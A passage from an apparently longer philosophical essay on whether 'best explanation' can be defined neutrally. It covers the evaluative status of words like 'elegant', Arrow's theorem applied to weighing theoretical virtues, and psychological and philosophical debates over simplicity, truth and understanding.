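A simple way to look for praise in a word is to deny the praise and listen for oddity. The encyclopedia's example is a speaker who says that mocking an insecure person for amusement is "cruel and not bad in any way for it", which sounds wrong. The same test gives different results for the words used of explanations:

| Sentence about an explanation | Does it sound odd? |
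|---|---|
| It is simpler, and in no way better for that | No |
| It is more general, and in no way better for that | No |
| It is more specific, and in no way worse for that | No |
| It is vaguer, and in no way worse for that | Slightly |
| It is ad hoc, and in no way worse for that | Yes |
| It is simplistic, and in no way worse for that | Yes |
| It is clumsier, and in no way worse for that | Yes |
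| It is more elegant, and in no way better for that | Somewhat |

These judgements rest on how the words sound, and some speakers will disagree about the doubtful cases. The judgement about "simpler" is fairly secure, since Woodward says almost exactly this about the hypothesis that coffee causes heart attacks, and readers who disagree with him don't think he has misused the word. The judgement about "more general" is secure too, since the rule about hexed salt explains no better when it also covers sugar. Whether "ad hoc" is a criticism depends on what it describes, because an ad hoc committee is no worse for having one temporary purpose.

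If a sentence can apply a word while denying any praise or blame and still sound fine, that is good evidence that the word only describes. If the sentence sounds odd, that is weaker evidence that praise or blame is part of the word's meaning, because other kinds of implication also produce oddity. "Shaq is tall but agile, and his agility isn't unexpected given his height" sounds nearly contradictory, even though "but" reports the same facts as "and" and only suggests a contrast. Väyrynen can therefore say that "cruel and not bad in any way for it" sounds wrong because it conflicts with an assumption that speakers share.

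The milder result for "elegant" may reflect a general difference between praise and blame. In a 2021 survey, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found that people more readily accept calling someone "friendly" or "courageous" while denying any praise than calling someone "rude" or "selfish" while denying any blame. Later work suggests that the same may hold for "good" and "bad", which are evaluative if any words are, so the relative ease of denying the praise in "elegant" doesn't show that the word is neutral.

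The test also leaves open what an elegant explanation is better at. "It is more elegant, and no better as an explanation" sounds natural. In the preface to his popular book on relativity, Einstein endorsed the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's advice to leave elegance to the tailor and the cobbler. He was excusing his own repetitive presentation, and he clearly knew what "elegant" meant. Elegance might make a theory more pleasant to study without making it explain any better, just as a handsome binding makes a novel a better object without making it a better novel. So even if "elegant" is a word of praise, anyone who wants elegance to count towards the best explanation needs a principle linking it to how well a theory explains. Keas and Mackonis can agree that elegance is good and still disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

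### Much achieved by few means

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley gave a reason to expect that any neutral definition of elegance, such as "much achieved by few means", will fail. He called a word aesthetic if people need taste or sensitivity to apply it, and "elegant" was one of his examples. He claimed that no set of non-aesthetic features is ever enough to guarantee that an aesthetic word applies.

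Sibley contrasted "delicate" with "intelligent". There is no fixed list of conditions for being intelligent, but if a child masters facts quickly, follows complicated instructions and solves hard chess problems, at some point we can't deny that the child is intelligent. No similar list of features would force us to call a vase delicate. If someone tells us that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, we can still wonder whether it is delicate or insipid, because insipid vases have the same kinds of feature. Sibley allowed some exceptions, such as glassware, where thinner often does mean more delicate, but he remarked that in some of these cases "delicate" may just mean "thin". Descriptions can also rule out an aesthetic word. For example, a painting made up of a few pale bars can't be garish.

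The proposed definition of elegance fails in the way he would predict. The thief who smashed the driver's window got the bag with one blow, and nobody would call the theft elegant. Kitcher's pattern "God wants it, and whatever God wants happens" yields every truth from a single form of argument, but it is a crude explanation of anything. We could exclude these cases by requiring means that are "well suited" to the task, or that involve no "brute force", but those phrases are evaluative. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calls a computer program elegant if no shorter program produces the same output. This definition is exact and useful, but the shortest program can be an unreadable tangle, which most programmers would not call elegant. Chaitin's "elegant" describes a program without praising it, as "delicate" can describe thin glass.

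Sibley's claim doesn't show that "elegant" is a word of praise. He treated whether a work's aesthetic qualities make it good as a separate question, and he noted that we also apply simple color words, such as "red", without following rules. "Red" is hard to define, but it is neutral. His claim is also compatible with the view that elegance depends wholly on neutral features, since he held that a thing has its aesthetic qualities *because of* features that anyone can see or hear. This dependence is especially clear for explanations, because the full text of an explanation leaves nothing out, as a description of a vase would, and two explanations that match word for word can't differ in elegance. If Sibley is right, someone may read everything that makes an explanation elegant and still not see that it is elegant.

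### How mathematicians use the words

Many mathematicians have thought elegance is close to simplicity, and Michael Atiyah called the two more or less synonymous. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested this idea by asking 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. Each then rated, on a five-point scale, how accurately 80 adjectives described that proof.

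The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They found five groups but set one aside because hardly anyone had applied its words, such as "crude" and "careless", to their proof. They named the other four aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" and "elegant" belonged to aesthetics, along with "striking" and "ingenious". "Simple" belonged to intricacy, at the opposite end from "dense" and "difficult". The four groups were nearly independent of each other.

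They also calculated the correlation between each adjective and "beautiful". A correlation of 1 would mean that the proofs ranked in the same order on both words, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| deep | 0.53 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

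"Beautiful" and "elegant" were the most highly correlated pair among the 80 words, but "elegant" and "simple" had a correlation of only 0.15. On this evidence, mathematicians don't use "elegant" to mean "simple". Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people link beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, so the beautiful proofs that come to mind are mostly simple.

The result is weaker evidence against defining elegance as "much achieved by few means". Even if that definition were correct, simplicity alone might be a poor guide to elegance, because a routine proof of a trivial result is simple but achieves very little. The ratings fit this reading to some extent, since "elegant" leaned slightly towards the simple end of the intricacy scale and "deep" slightly towards the intricate end. To test the definition, researchers would have to compare proofs that achieve the same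 amount and see whether mathematicians find the simpler ones more elegant.

Each participant also rated a different proof, so the study shows which words mathematicians tend to apply together, but not whether they agree about particular proofs. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess the same proof and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions. Sa and colleagues later found more agreement when they had British and Chinese mathematicians compare pieces of mathematics for beauty. Inglis and Aberdein also showed experimentally, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tend to move towards those of others. These results don't settle whether "elegant" is evaluative, because people can also disagree about descriptive matters, such as who is bald, and can conform to a group even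 when judging the length of a line. But they are a problem for a neutral definition such as "what mathematicians call elegant", which would have to specify which mathematicians, and whether they had already heard each other's opinions.

Some philosophers think that talk of beauty in mathematics is really about understanding. The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota held that a beautiful proof is an enlightening one. If he were right, elegance would have an obvious place among the explanatory virtues, because an explanation is supposed to enlighten. The correlation of 0.57 gives his view some support, but "elegant" correlated with "beautiful" more strongly than "enlightening" did, and "explanatory" hardly correlated with it at all. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, tested the idea more directly by asking undergraduates to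 rate a proof's aesthetic qualities and then measuring how well they understood it. Students who said they understood the proof tended to rate it more highly, but two tests of their actual understanding had almost no relationship to the ratings. Experienced mathematicians might give a different result. For these students, beauty was associated with feeling that they understood the proof, which is a weaker reason to favor an explanation than actually understanding it.

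## How the virtues are weighed against each other

If every virtue, even elegance, had a neutral measure, we could draw up a table of how simple, general and accurate each explanation is. But unless one explanation came first in every column, the table would not show which is best. The driver can rank theft first without deciding how much each virtue counts, but she has to decide once she finds the football on the back seat.

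### Shared criteria and different choices

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice between scientific theories to "mob psychology". He replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists share good criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But he thought two scientists who accept all five can still choose differently, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria conflict.

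One of his examples is the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy and Copernicus's Sun-centered astronomy. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the accepted physics, which used a stationary central Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler in only one sense. It needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planet's motion, while Ptolemy's needed two, but predicting a planet's exact position took about as much calculation in either system.

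A single criterion can also favor different theories in different respects. Oxygen theory better explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, but only phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Chemists who cared only about accuracy still had to decide which facts mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree about that without violating any criterion.

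In a postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn wrote that criteria such as simplicity "function as values". Two people can both value honesty and kindness but disagree about whether to tell a friend that he sings badly. By contrast, people who accept a rule such as "choose the theory with fewer adjustable parameters" can disagree only about how to count the parameters.

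John Norton objects in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that the word "values" suggests scientists choose their criteria freely. If two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but people can legitimately hold opposing values. The objection seems fair. Kuhn's examples show that the shared criteria don't determine a choice, but not that every way of weighing them is equally good. Baseball analysts who weigh runs differently can learn from the results that one of them was wrong.

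Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that Kuhn's two difficulties are one. If Copernicus's theory is mathematically simpler but no easier to use, we can list mathematical simplicity and ease of use as separate, clear criteria. We then only have to decide how much each counts.

### Three theories in a circle

We might hope to avoid that decision by letting the majority of virtues settle the matter. Suppose that three theories come in these orders:

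| | Simplicity | Generality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

Theory A can be better than theory B on simplicity and accuracy, while B is better than theory C on simplicity and generality, and C is better than A on generality and accuracy. If the better theory is the one that wins on most of the three virtues, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so none of them is the best. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

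If scientists compared the theories two at a time, the winner would depend on which pair they compared first. If they began with A and B, they would discard B and then prefer C to A. If they began with B and C, they would discard C and then prefer A to B.

Another method is to give a theory two points for each first place and one for each second place. Here every theory gets three points. If new work shows that C is less general than A, the order for generality becomes B, A, C, which gives A four points and B three. A has moved ahead of B, although nobody has learned anything about how A and B compare on any virtue.

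### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these failures are not peculiar to majorities and points. He was studying how a society could combine its members' preferences into one ranking. Okasha's idea was to put virtues in place of the members and theories in place of the options. Arrow's four conditions on an acceptable method then become:

- The method gives an overall ranking of the theories, however the separate virtues order them.
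- If one theory is ahead of another on every virtue, it is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two theories depends only on how each virtue orders those two, and not on where any third theory comes.
- No virtue always prevails. In other words, there is no virtue such that a theory that is ahead on it is always ahead overall.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting breaks the first condition because it can produce a circle instead of a ranking. Awarding points breaks the third, and ranking theories by simplicity alone breaks the fourth.

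Okasha points out that this result is quite different from Kuhn's. Kuhn thought that many methods are acceptable, with no way to single one out, but if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories, no method is acceptable. Someone who wants a neutral phrase to replace "best" would then have no candidates, rather than the excess of candidates that Kuhn's view implies.

### Giving up a condition

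The result applies only when there are at least three theories to choose from, and Kuhn's own examples mostly involve two. With two theories, majority voting meets all four conditions. But Okasha notes that scientists often face more than two. For example, when two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

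Another response is to let one virtue always prevail. An empiricist, who thinks that observation is the only real test of a theory, might always prefer the theory that fits the data better and use simplicity only to break ties. This method meets the other three conditions. Okasha objects that with more than two virtues, someone must decide which breaks ties first, and that the theory that fits the data best is often overfitted, because measurements contain errors. Marcel Weber has proposed fruitfulness as the virtue that always prevails. Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, answers that accuracy and simplicity obviously matter too, however important fruitfulness is.

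Michael Morreau objected to the first condition instead. A voting method should be ready for any set of preferences, because voters could have had different ones. But if A has fewer parameters than B, there is no possible situation in which B has fewer than A, so a method for choosing theories need not cover that case. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepted that he had overlooked this point, but added that it doesn't remove the threat, because mathematicians have proved results like Arrow's for many restricted sets of rankings.

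For two virtues, with the order for simplicity fixed, the economist John Weymark showed that acceptable methods exist, at least when there are no ties. But among any three theories, there is always some pair whose order depends on one virtue alone. One such method always puts the simplest theory first and ranks the others by accuracy. It meets Arrow's remaining conditions but isn't a good method, because the simplest theory would win even if it fit none of the data.

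### Scores instead of rankings

The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on how little information the method receives. A ranking shows that one explanation is simpler than another, but not by how much. Scores would show this, but avoiding Arrow's result also requires some way to compare a difference on one virtue with a difference on another.

Suppose theory X scores 5 for simplicity and 2 for accuracy, and theory Y scores 3 for each. If we add the scores, X scores higher, by 7 to 6. If we measure accuracy in units a third of the size, as when we change from yards to feet, X has 5 + 6 = 11 and Y has 3 + 9 = 12, so Y scores higher, even though a change of units should not affect which theory is better.

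Multiplying the scores avoids the problem. X wins by 10 to 9 in the first units and by 30 to 27 in the second. This works if every scale has a true zero and no score is negative. Okasha cites a theorem showing that Arrow's difficulty disappears under these conditions. Multiplying in effect compares percentages, so a theory can make up for being 10 percent less general if it is more accurate by a large enough percentage.

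But we could also square one of the scores before multiplying. If we square simplicity, X wins by 50 to 27, and if we square accuracy, Y wins by 27 to 20. Neither result depends on the units. Instead of choosing weights, as we did when adding, we now have to choose powers, and the scores don't determine which to use. Okasha draws the same general conclusion, that anyone who escapes Arrow's difficulty in this way is likely to face Kuhn's.

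Stegenga doubts that scientists often have such scores. Biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes consist of protein or DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Even accuracy can be scored in more than one way. Statisticians usually add up the squares of a theory's errors, but they could add up the fourth powers instead. If one theory misses four measurements by 2 each and another misses them by 3, 1, 1 and 1, the second is more accurate by squares (12 against 16) and the first by fourth powers (64 against 84). Okasha replies that squares have advantages that make the choice less arbitrary than this suggests, but he agrees that comparable scores are available only in some parts of science. Formulas such as AIC include only two virtues, fit and simplicity.

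### Grades

Since full scores are rare and rankings contain too little information, some philosophers have proposed using grades. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* uses shared verbal assessments to avoid Okasha's impossibility result. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) develops a similar idea with a scale that runs from "Excellent" down to "Poor" or "Bad". He shows that infinitely many grading methods meet conditions much like Arrow's, but only Majority Judgment also meets a further requirement that limits the effect of a mistaken grade.

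This method gives each theory its middle grade. If two theories have the same middle grade, the next grades on either side decide. The theory with the higher grades wins, or, if neither has higher grades, the one whose grades are closer together. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades the two systems like this:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
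| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Ptolemy's three grades are "Good", "Good" and "Fair", and Copernicus's are "Very Good", "Good" and "Bad". Both have a middle grade of "Good", so the other two grades break the tie. Ptolemy wins because "Good" and "Fair" are closer together than "Very Good" and "Bad". But if simplicity counts double, Ptolemy has two grades of "Good" and two of "Fair", while Copernicus has two of "Very Good", one "Good" and one "Bad", and Copernicus wins.

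So Majority Judgment combines the grades but needs someone to supply the weights. It also starts from evaluative words. Calling Copernicus's theory "very good" in simplicity is a judgement, while saying that it needs one circle per planet states a neutral fact. We could define "Very Good" as "needs one circle per planet", but then we would have to justify putting the boundary between grades there. Grades may describe scientific judgement well, but they don't help someone who wants to avoid evaluative words.

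### Where the weights come from

A set of weights can be neutral. The driver's brother proposed that one more fact is worth two extra events, and anyone can apply those weights without caring about explanations. But the claim that these are the *right* weights is a linking principle, a more exact one than "simplicity makes an explanation better".

Even if every virtue gets the same weight, the result depends on how we divide the virtues up. In the example of the circle, suppose we follow Okasha's advice and split simplicity into simple mathematics and ease of calculation, and that the order is A, B, C on both. There are now four virtues. A beats B by three to one and ties with C, so no theory beats A. If we split generality instead, no theory beats B.

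The result of the weighing also depends on which virtues we include. Stegenga remarks that philosophers have no principled way to determine the list of virtues, whereas an election has one for determining who the voters are. Helen Longino's list, for example, includes applicability to human needs.

We could use the weights that scientists actually use, which a historian could discover without rating any theory. But if Kuhn is right, different scientists use different weights, so we would need a way to combine their opinions. Boyer-Kassem shows that two ways of combining the same opinions can give different results. In his example, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. If each scientist first reaches an overall grade and we then take the middle one, the first theory wins. If we first take the scientists' middle grade on each criterion and then combine the criteria, the second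 theory wins.

An aim could give the weights a better foundation. Akaike's theorem sets the penalty for each parameter according to what helps predict new data, and the aim of truth or understanding might set the weights for explanations in the same way. Without an aim, we can still rank one explanation above another if it is better under every set of weights that a reasonable person would accept. This allows for comparisons that are too close to call, as in the example of the circle. But "reasonable" is normative, and if we consider every possible set of weights instead, we can rank one explanation above another only if it is no worse on any virtue.

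### The virtues as parts of a probability

Probability theory may seem to make it unnecessary to choose weights for the virtues. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them in response to evidence. They rank hypotheses by multiplying how probable each one was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) treats explanatory values as ways of carrying out this reasoning, with each virtue corresponding to a part of the calculation.

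The rules of probability make such a division possible. For a hypothesis h and two facts, e₁ and e₂, the probability of h given both facts is proportional to

P(h) × P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h) × L

where L = P(e₁ and e₂ | h) / [P(e₁ | h) × P(e₂ | h)]

P(h) can reflect the simplicity and plausibility of the hypothesis. The next two factors show how well it accounts for each fact separately. L is greater than 1 if, according to the hypothesis, the facts tend to occur together, so it captures something like unification. Here are some invented figures for the smashed window and the missing bag:

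| | Theft | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Probability of the smashed window | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the missing bag | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| L | 1.8 | 1 |
| Product | 0.00045 | 0.000036 |

Theft comes out 12.5 times as probable as the ball, partly because thieves who smash windows usually take something. Nobody had to decide how to weigh unification against fit, because the rules of probability require each factor to enter once.

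But the calculation doesn't determine how much simplicity should raise a hypothesis's probability before the evidence is considered. Stegenga argues that if simplicity, scope and fruitfulness together determine this prior probability, we need a method for combining them, and we face Arrow's difficulty again. If probabilities replace the virtues instead, he thinks we lose what makes a theory good, because a probability only measures a theory's merits, whereas simplicity may be one of them. The calculation also selects what Lipton called the likeliest explanation, which may not be the one that gives the most understanding. So it is a good way to combine the virtues as signs of truth, but that doesn't show that it measures how good an explanation is.

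### One disease or two

Psychologists have measured how people make the trade-off. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to explain the symptoms of an imaginary alien called Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms and two others cause one each, so Treda could have the first disease alone or the other two together. When the students were not told how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

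In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the first disease, and 268 and 280 had the other two. The chance of having both of the other two is 268/750 × 280/750, or about 0.13, which is twice the chance of having the first (50/750, or about 0.07). Even so, 67 percent chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, 39 percent still did. Lombrozo calculated that the students as a group behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as probable as the other. Otherwise, they took account of the frequencies about as they should have.

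The figure of four is the kind of weight Kuhn thought scientists apply, except that it is an average over a group. It describes the students without evaluating them, and it doesn't seem to be the right weight for a doctor who wants a correct diagnosis. The frequencies already reflect how unusual it is to have two diseases, so a doctor who knows them and gives extra weight to simplicity counts the same consideration twice. The students' choices weren't necessarily mistakes, because they were asked only which explanation was most satisfying.

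In the third experiment, however, students who preferred the single disease also overestimated how common it was. The students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease, and later estimated how common the diseases were. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, those who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that it affected 19 percent of aliens, and those who had chosen the pair estimated 8 percent. The true figure was just under 7 percent.

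The last experiment suggests that most of the students valued simplicity as a sign of probability. Lombrozo told some students how many aliens had both of the other diseases, so they didn't have to work it out. Only 17 percent of them chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent earlier at the same frequencies. Other students didn't get this figure but were asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46 percent of them chose the single disease.

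### Everyday explanations

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes prefer the more complex explanation. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* discusses a 2017 study in which Zemla and colleagues took 24 plain-language explanations from an online question-and-answer forum, on topics in history, public health, law and social policy. Each of 235 participants read one explanation and rated its quality and 20 other features.

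Fourteen of the features were related to quality. Quality had a correlation of 0.82 with how well the parts of the explanation fit together and 0.79 with how well the writer expressed it. People tended to rate more complex explanations as better (a correlation of 0.49). Explanations with more separate causes also got higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for how much each one explained. In a follow-up experiment, people preferred an explanation with two causes to one with either cause alone.

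A correlation of 0.82 accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in quality, and one of 0.49 for about a quarter, so no single feature could replace "good" in these ratings. A formula that combined all 20 features would fit better, but with only 24 explanations it would probably overfit.

People's preferences also vary with the kind of case. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. They preferred one cause only modestly when the alternative was two causes that had to act together to produce a single effect, and in a third arrangement they preferred the more complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, treat the preferences for simplicity and complexity as opposing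 rules of thumb. This makes sense in terms of probability, since an extra cause makes a hypothesis less probable beforehand but often makes the effect more probable if the hypothesis is true.

These results are strong evidence that people don't use "better explanation" to mean "simpler explanation", but they don't settle whether people *should* prefer simple explanations. In the forum study, good writing predicted the ratings almost as well as coherence did, yet few people would conclude that a clumsily worded explanation of a war explains the war less well. We need a standard that doesn't come from the ratings to separate the features that make an explanation better from those that merely impress readers.

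In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found in three studies that people rate a kind of explanation more highly when it supports the inferences their current task requires. We should expect ratings to change with the task if the right weights depend on what an explanation is for, though someone who thinks there is one correct set of weights could see this as a bias.

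## Defining "best" by what explanation is for

If people rate explanations differently when they have different tasks, "best" may be short for "best for some purpose". A purpose could also determine how much each virtue counts, as the aim of winning determines how much a run counts in baseball. The best explanation would then be the one that does the most to achieve the purpose of explanation, and it would be a factual question which one does. This proposal depends on finding the right purpose.

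### Norms as engineering

Kim and other critics complained that Quine had replaced the study of good reasoning with the psychology of actual reasoning. *Epistemology as Engineering?* (Wrenn, 2006) examines the answer Quine gave in 1986. Quine called the theory of how we ought to form beliefs "a branch of engineering", whose goal is truth or, more cautiously, prediction. When engineers tell a town how it ought to build a bridge, the "ought" depends on the site, the traffic and the town's wish for a bridge that stands. Once the engineers state these conditions, they are only reporting which designs will stand. Quine thought a norm of belief likewise "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed", meaning when we state the goal.

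Wrenn gives the example of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Researchers used it for years to infer where the brain was processing information, although nobody had measured the two together. In 2001, Logothetis and colleagues did so and found that blood flow matched the signals a region receives and processes but not the signals it sends out. Calling fMRI a good way to locate regions that are receiving signals and a bad way to locate regions that are sending them therefore describes only what the method can detect.

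The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in the 1980s that all rules of scientific method depend on goals in this way. "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is incomplete without a goal, such as "if you want risky theories". Historians could then check whether scientists who followed the rule achieved that goal better than those who didn't. The linking principle "simplicity makes an explanation better" would become "simpler explanations serve this aim better than complicated ones", and evidence could refute that claim.

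This kind of definition seems to pass Moore's open-question test, but only while the purpose of explaining is left unnamed. Wrenn points out that "Is promoting epistemic ends epistemically good?" is not an open question, and "Is the explanation that best serves the purpose of explaining the best explanation?" seems no more open. But if we name the purpose as "being true" or "giving understanding", we can sensibly ask whether the explanation that does this most is the best one. People who disagreed about the virtues may then disagree about the aim.

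### The likeliest and the loveliest

If the aim is truth, the best explanation is the one that Lipton called the likeliest. Inference to the best explanation is then safe, but Lipton rejected this definition because explanation contributes nothing to the inference.

Lipton preferred the loveliest explanation, the one that would give the most understanding, and claimed that it is also the likeliest. Elliott quotes an observation of his that supports this claim. Scientists decide which theory to believe by features such as scope, precision, simplicity and fit with background belief, and most of the features they use also seem to make explanations good. The overlap suggests that people use loveliness as a guide to truth, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Lipton called this doubt "Voltaire's objection", after the writer who mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

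Bueno and Shalkowski (2020), in *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, argue from the history of astronomy that theoretical virtues can lead us away from the truth. Ptolemy's system agreed with the accepted physics, accounted for the times when Mars appears to move backwards, and built every motion from circles. Copernicus had no comparable physics for a moving Earth. Bueno and Shalkowski conclude that astronomers who judged by the usual virtues would have kept the wrong system.

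John Norton scores the same two systems the other way in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. According to Copernicus, the planets appear to wobble in step because we watch them from a moving Earth, while Ptolemy's followers had to treat the matching wobbles as a coincidence. Norton thinks this harmony won the argument for Copernicus. Bueno and Shalkowski count agreement with physics as unity, whereas Norton counts a single cause for many appearances. The case shows that nobody can test whether the virtues lead to truth until someone says how to score them, but it doesn't show that the virtues mislead us.

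Bueno and Shalkowski also pose a dilemma. If a virtue belongs to the theory alone, nothing guarantees that the world will match the theory. If it depends on the world, we can't use it to choose between theories when the evidence hasn't decided between them. The first half sets too high a standard, because a virtue can be a sign of truth without guaranteeing it. For example, a model's number of adjustable parameters depends only on the model, yet Akaike's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, it helps predict how accurate the model will be.

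### Virtues that make a theory useful

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, held that science should have a more modest aim, which is to find theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything we can observe. Consistency, empirical adequacy and the amount a theory tells us about observable things all serve this aim. He called the other virtues pragmatic, because they concern our use of a theory and not its relation to the world. If we care more about one sort of question than another, we have a reason to work with a theory that answers it, but no reason to think the theory is true. He thought it absurd to suppose that the world is "more likely to be simple than complicated".

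Van Fraassen also denied that scientists put explanation first. Newton could leave the cause of gravity unexplained, but he couldn't have left his theory inconsistent. Quantum theory predicts correlations between particles that have interacted and then separated, without giving any mechanism for them. Physicists took an interest in rival theories that supplied a mechanism and made different predictions, but according to van Fraassen, none asked for a mechanism that would leave every prediction of quantum theory unchanged. He agreed that the search for explanations has often been useful, but he thought it was useful because it led to theories we have more reason to believe are empirically adequate.

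On this view, part of "best explanation" is fairly neutral, because whether a theory fits what we observe is a factual matter. The rest depends on what a particular person wants to know, which a psychologist could also describe in neutral terms. But a sceptic like Harman can't both accept this account and keep his contrast between protons and moral facts. Van Fraassen thinks that a scientist who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. If he is right, the fact that protons best explain a trail in a cloud chamber is a reason to use the theory of protons, but not to believe that protons exist.

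### Does a theory that says more have less chance of being true?

In 1983 van Fraassen gave a general argument against treating explanatory virtues as reasons for belief. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. If one theory gives all the information that another gives, and more besides, it is no more likely to be true.
2. A feature of a theory gives us more reason to believe it only if the feature makes it more likely to be true.
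3. So features that make a theory more informative are not reasons to believe it.

Better explanations often say more, so the argument seems to show that being a better explanation is no reason for belief. Its first premise follows from the laws of probability. For example, "a thief broke the window to pay a gambling debt" can't be more probable than "a thief broke the window", although it explains more.

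McCain and Poston reply that the first premise applies only when one theory contains the other. Newton, for example, replaced Kepler's law about a planet's speed at different points in its orbit with a more general theory, instead of adding his own laws to Kepler's. Similarly, neither the theft hypothesis nor the stray-ball hypothesis contains the other, so the premise doesn't prevent the more informative one from being more probable. McKay, replying to van Fraassen in 2023, also objected that a theory and a part of that theory are not competing explanations.

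McCain and Poston add that the reasoning would forbid nearly all learning. Whenever we add an uncertain belief to our other beliefs, we lower the probability that all of them are true. Suppose that two facts are certain and that only two hypotheses could explain them. The first hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.3 and gives each fact a probability of 0.9. The second starts at 0.7 and gives each fact a probability of 0.3. If the facts are independent given either hypothesis, the first hypothesis now has the probability

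(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.243 / 0.306, or about 0.79

Adding this hypothesis to the two facts lowers the probability that the whole set of beliefs is true from 1 to 0.79. But the probability of the hypothesis has risen from 0.3 to 0.79, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

McKay likewise argued that van Fraassen's reasoning absurdly implies that no theory gains support from fitting the data. A theory that correctly predicts an eclipse says more than the same theory without the prediction, so on that reasoning the prediction would not support the theory.

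These replies defeat the general argument, but they don't show that loveliness is a sign of truth. In the example, the first hypothesis gains support because it makes the facts more probable. McCain and Poston take this to reflect the quality of the explanation, but someone who doubts that explanation matters can do the same calculation without mentioning explanation.

They give a better example of an explanation making its own contribution. Suppose statistics already make it almost certain that smoking causes cancer, and scientists then discover how. The probability may hardly change, but the conclusion is more secure, because the mechanism would still support it if part of the data turned out to be fabricated.

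### Does a virtuous hypothesis give more understanding?

If the aim is understanding, the listed virtues should measure how much understanding a hypothesis would give if it were true. Elliott argues that they don't. It is good for quarterbacks in American professional football to be socially active and aware, she notes, and by that standard Colin Kaepernick is a better quarterback than Patrick Mahomes, but Mahomes is better at playing quarterback. Similarly, an explanation can be better than its rival without being better at explaining, for instance because it is more probable or suits its audience better. If Elliott won a promotion after an award for punctuality, it is more helpful to mention the award than her grandparents' marriage, though both are among the causes.

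She then takes the virtues one at a time. In 1973 the illusionist Uri Geller, who claimed to have paranormal powers, failed to show any on a television programme after a sceptical magician had advised on the props. Geller said he was having an off night, a typical ad hoc hypothesis that viewers were right to doubt. But if he really had powers and was having an off night, that would explain his failure perfectly well.

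In Elliott's example for simplicity, a friend arrives without the fizzy drink that Elliott had asked her to buy. Perhaps the shop had run out, or perhaps the shop had run out and the friend had also forgotten her wallet. The second hypothesis is less simple, but if it were true, we would understand why she came without the drink at least as well. Elliott would still use virtues such as simplicity to decide what to believe, but she suggests calling the method "inference to the best theory".

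Her argument that the virtues don't measure understanding is convincing, but her wallet example is weaker support for relying on them. Elliott stipulates that the two hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand, and each guarantees that the friend arrives without the drink, so by the rules of probability they should still be equally plausible afterwards. If the forgotten wallet still seems harder to believe, we are probably remembering how seldom people forget their wallets. Simplicity may then add nothing beyond the plausibility that Elliott meant to hold fixed.

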